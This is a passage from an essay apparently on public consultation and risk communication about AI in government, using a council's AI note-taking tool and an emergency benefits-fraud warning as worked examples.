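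A government cannot prove that its motives are good, but before it consults people it can bind itself by publishing what their answers could change, what they could not change, and what answer would stop the project. Aaronson and Moreno use a scale with a similar purpose from IAP2, an association of people who run public consultations. The scale has five levels, called inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower, and organisers make a different promise at each. At the "involve" level, they promise to reflect people's concerns in the options and to explain how people's views influenced the decision, while at the "empower" level they promise, "We will implement what you decide."

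For example, a council that was thinking of buying a note-taking tool for its social workers could publish this before the first meeting:

> We have not signed a contract. We will not buy the tool if most members of a randomly chosen panel of care users oppose it. If they want different rules on consent or storage, we will adopt those rules or explain within two months why not. We cannot change the law that requires social workers to keep records.

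A council that had already decided would find the second sentence of that notice very awkward to publish. If it then bought the tool against the panel's wishes, everyone could see that it had broken its promise.

Officials could still make a promise so narrow that it is worthless, such as letting residents choose the software's name, but residents who know this in advance can decide not to attend. A government also should not promise to do whatever a majority wants. Most of the panel might accept a tool that regularly misunderstands people with strong accents, but those people's right to an accurate record should not depend on a vote.

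### When there is no time for dialogue

In late November 2026 attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British state benefits. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, although investigations were continuing. An incident like this can require an immediate warning. If criminals were using stolen records and cloned voices to impersonate benefits advisers, and were emptying 50 bank accounts an hour, another 2,400 people would lose their money while officials spent two days consulting claimants about the wording of a warning.

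One-way information is right in such a case because the claimants already want to keep their money, lack a fact that would help them, and can act on it as soon as they hear it. The warning relies only on the deficit model's first claim, that people do not know something.

The text could be short: "Hang up on anyone who asks for your bank details, and ring the number on your benefit letter. We do not yet know whose records the criminals have. We will tell you more at 6 pm." People would learn what to do, what officials do not yet know and when to expect more news. Burnham's statement lists investigations and reviews of cyber defences but gives ordinary people no instructions, and neither does NIST's statement on encryption. The department may have sent claimants instructions itself.

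Officials can do much of the listening before they need to issue a warning. They can test a standard warning on claimants, including some who distrust the department, and find out which phone number people would trust. They can also staff a line for replies, because a claimant will probably be the first to notice a new version of the fraud. In 1986 the British government was right to restrict sheep sales without consulting farmers first, but it was wrong to keep ignoring them when there was plenty of time to hear them.

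Officials may call something urgent to avoid an argument about it. Burnham said that countries must "urgently come together" on AI, but he hopes to reach the agreement during a presidency that lasts all of 2027, which leaves months to ask the public about it. Officials can skip the dialogue when people have to act before anyone could answer their questions, but they still owe people the answers afterwards.

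### How to draft a literacy programme or a risk message

An official can use the same four steps for a course, a leaflet or a non-emergency warning. The example here is a council's guide for people whose social workers want to use an AI tool to record their meetings.

1. **Name the decision people face.** Here, each person must decide whether to agree to the recording. If the official cannot name any decision, the programme may exist only to improve people's opinion of AI, or to worsen it. The official should also check who would otherwise go without information. In an EU country, for instance, the AI Act's literacy duty would cover the social worker but not the person she visits.
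2. **Find out what they already think.** The official interviews care users, including some who have refused, with open questions of the kind that the mental-models method uses. Perhaps 12 out of 30 believe that the tool decides how much care they get, and nine are afraid that the council will hold a refusal against them.
3. **Answer with facts what facts can answer, and the rest with rules or remedies.** The guide can correct the first belief by explaining that the tool writes a summary and a person makes the decision. It cannot remove the fear about refusing until the council makes refusal safe. The council could forbid staff to take a refusal into account, let people correct the summary before it goes on file, and name someone who will deal with complaints. If the council will not do this, the guide must not tell people that they have nothing to fear.
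4. **Publish what changed.** The council lists what people asked for, what it did and what it rejected, with reasons, and sends the list to everyone it interviewed. Six months later it checks whether people know that they can refuse, and how many have corrected a summary. It should not judge the guide by how many agree to the recording, because some people may refuse for the first time once they know that they can.
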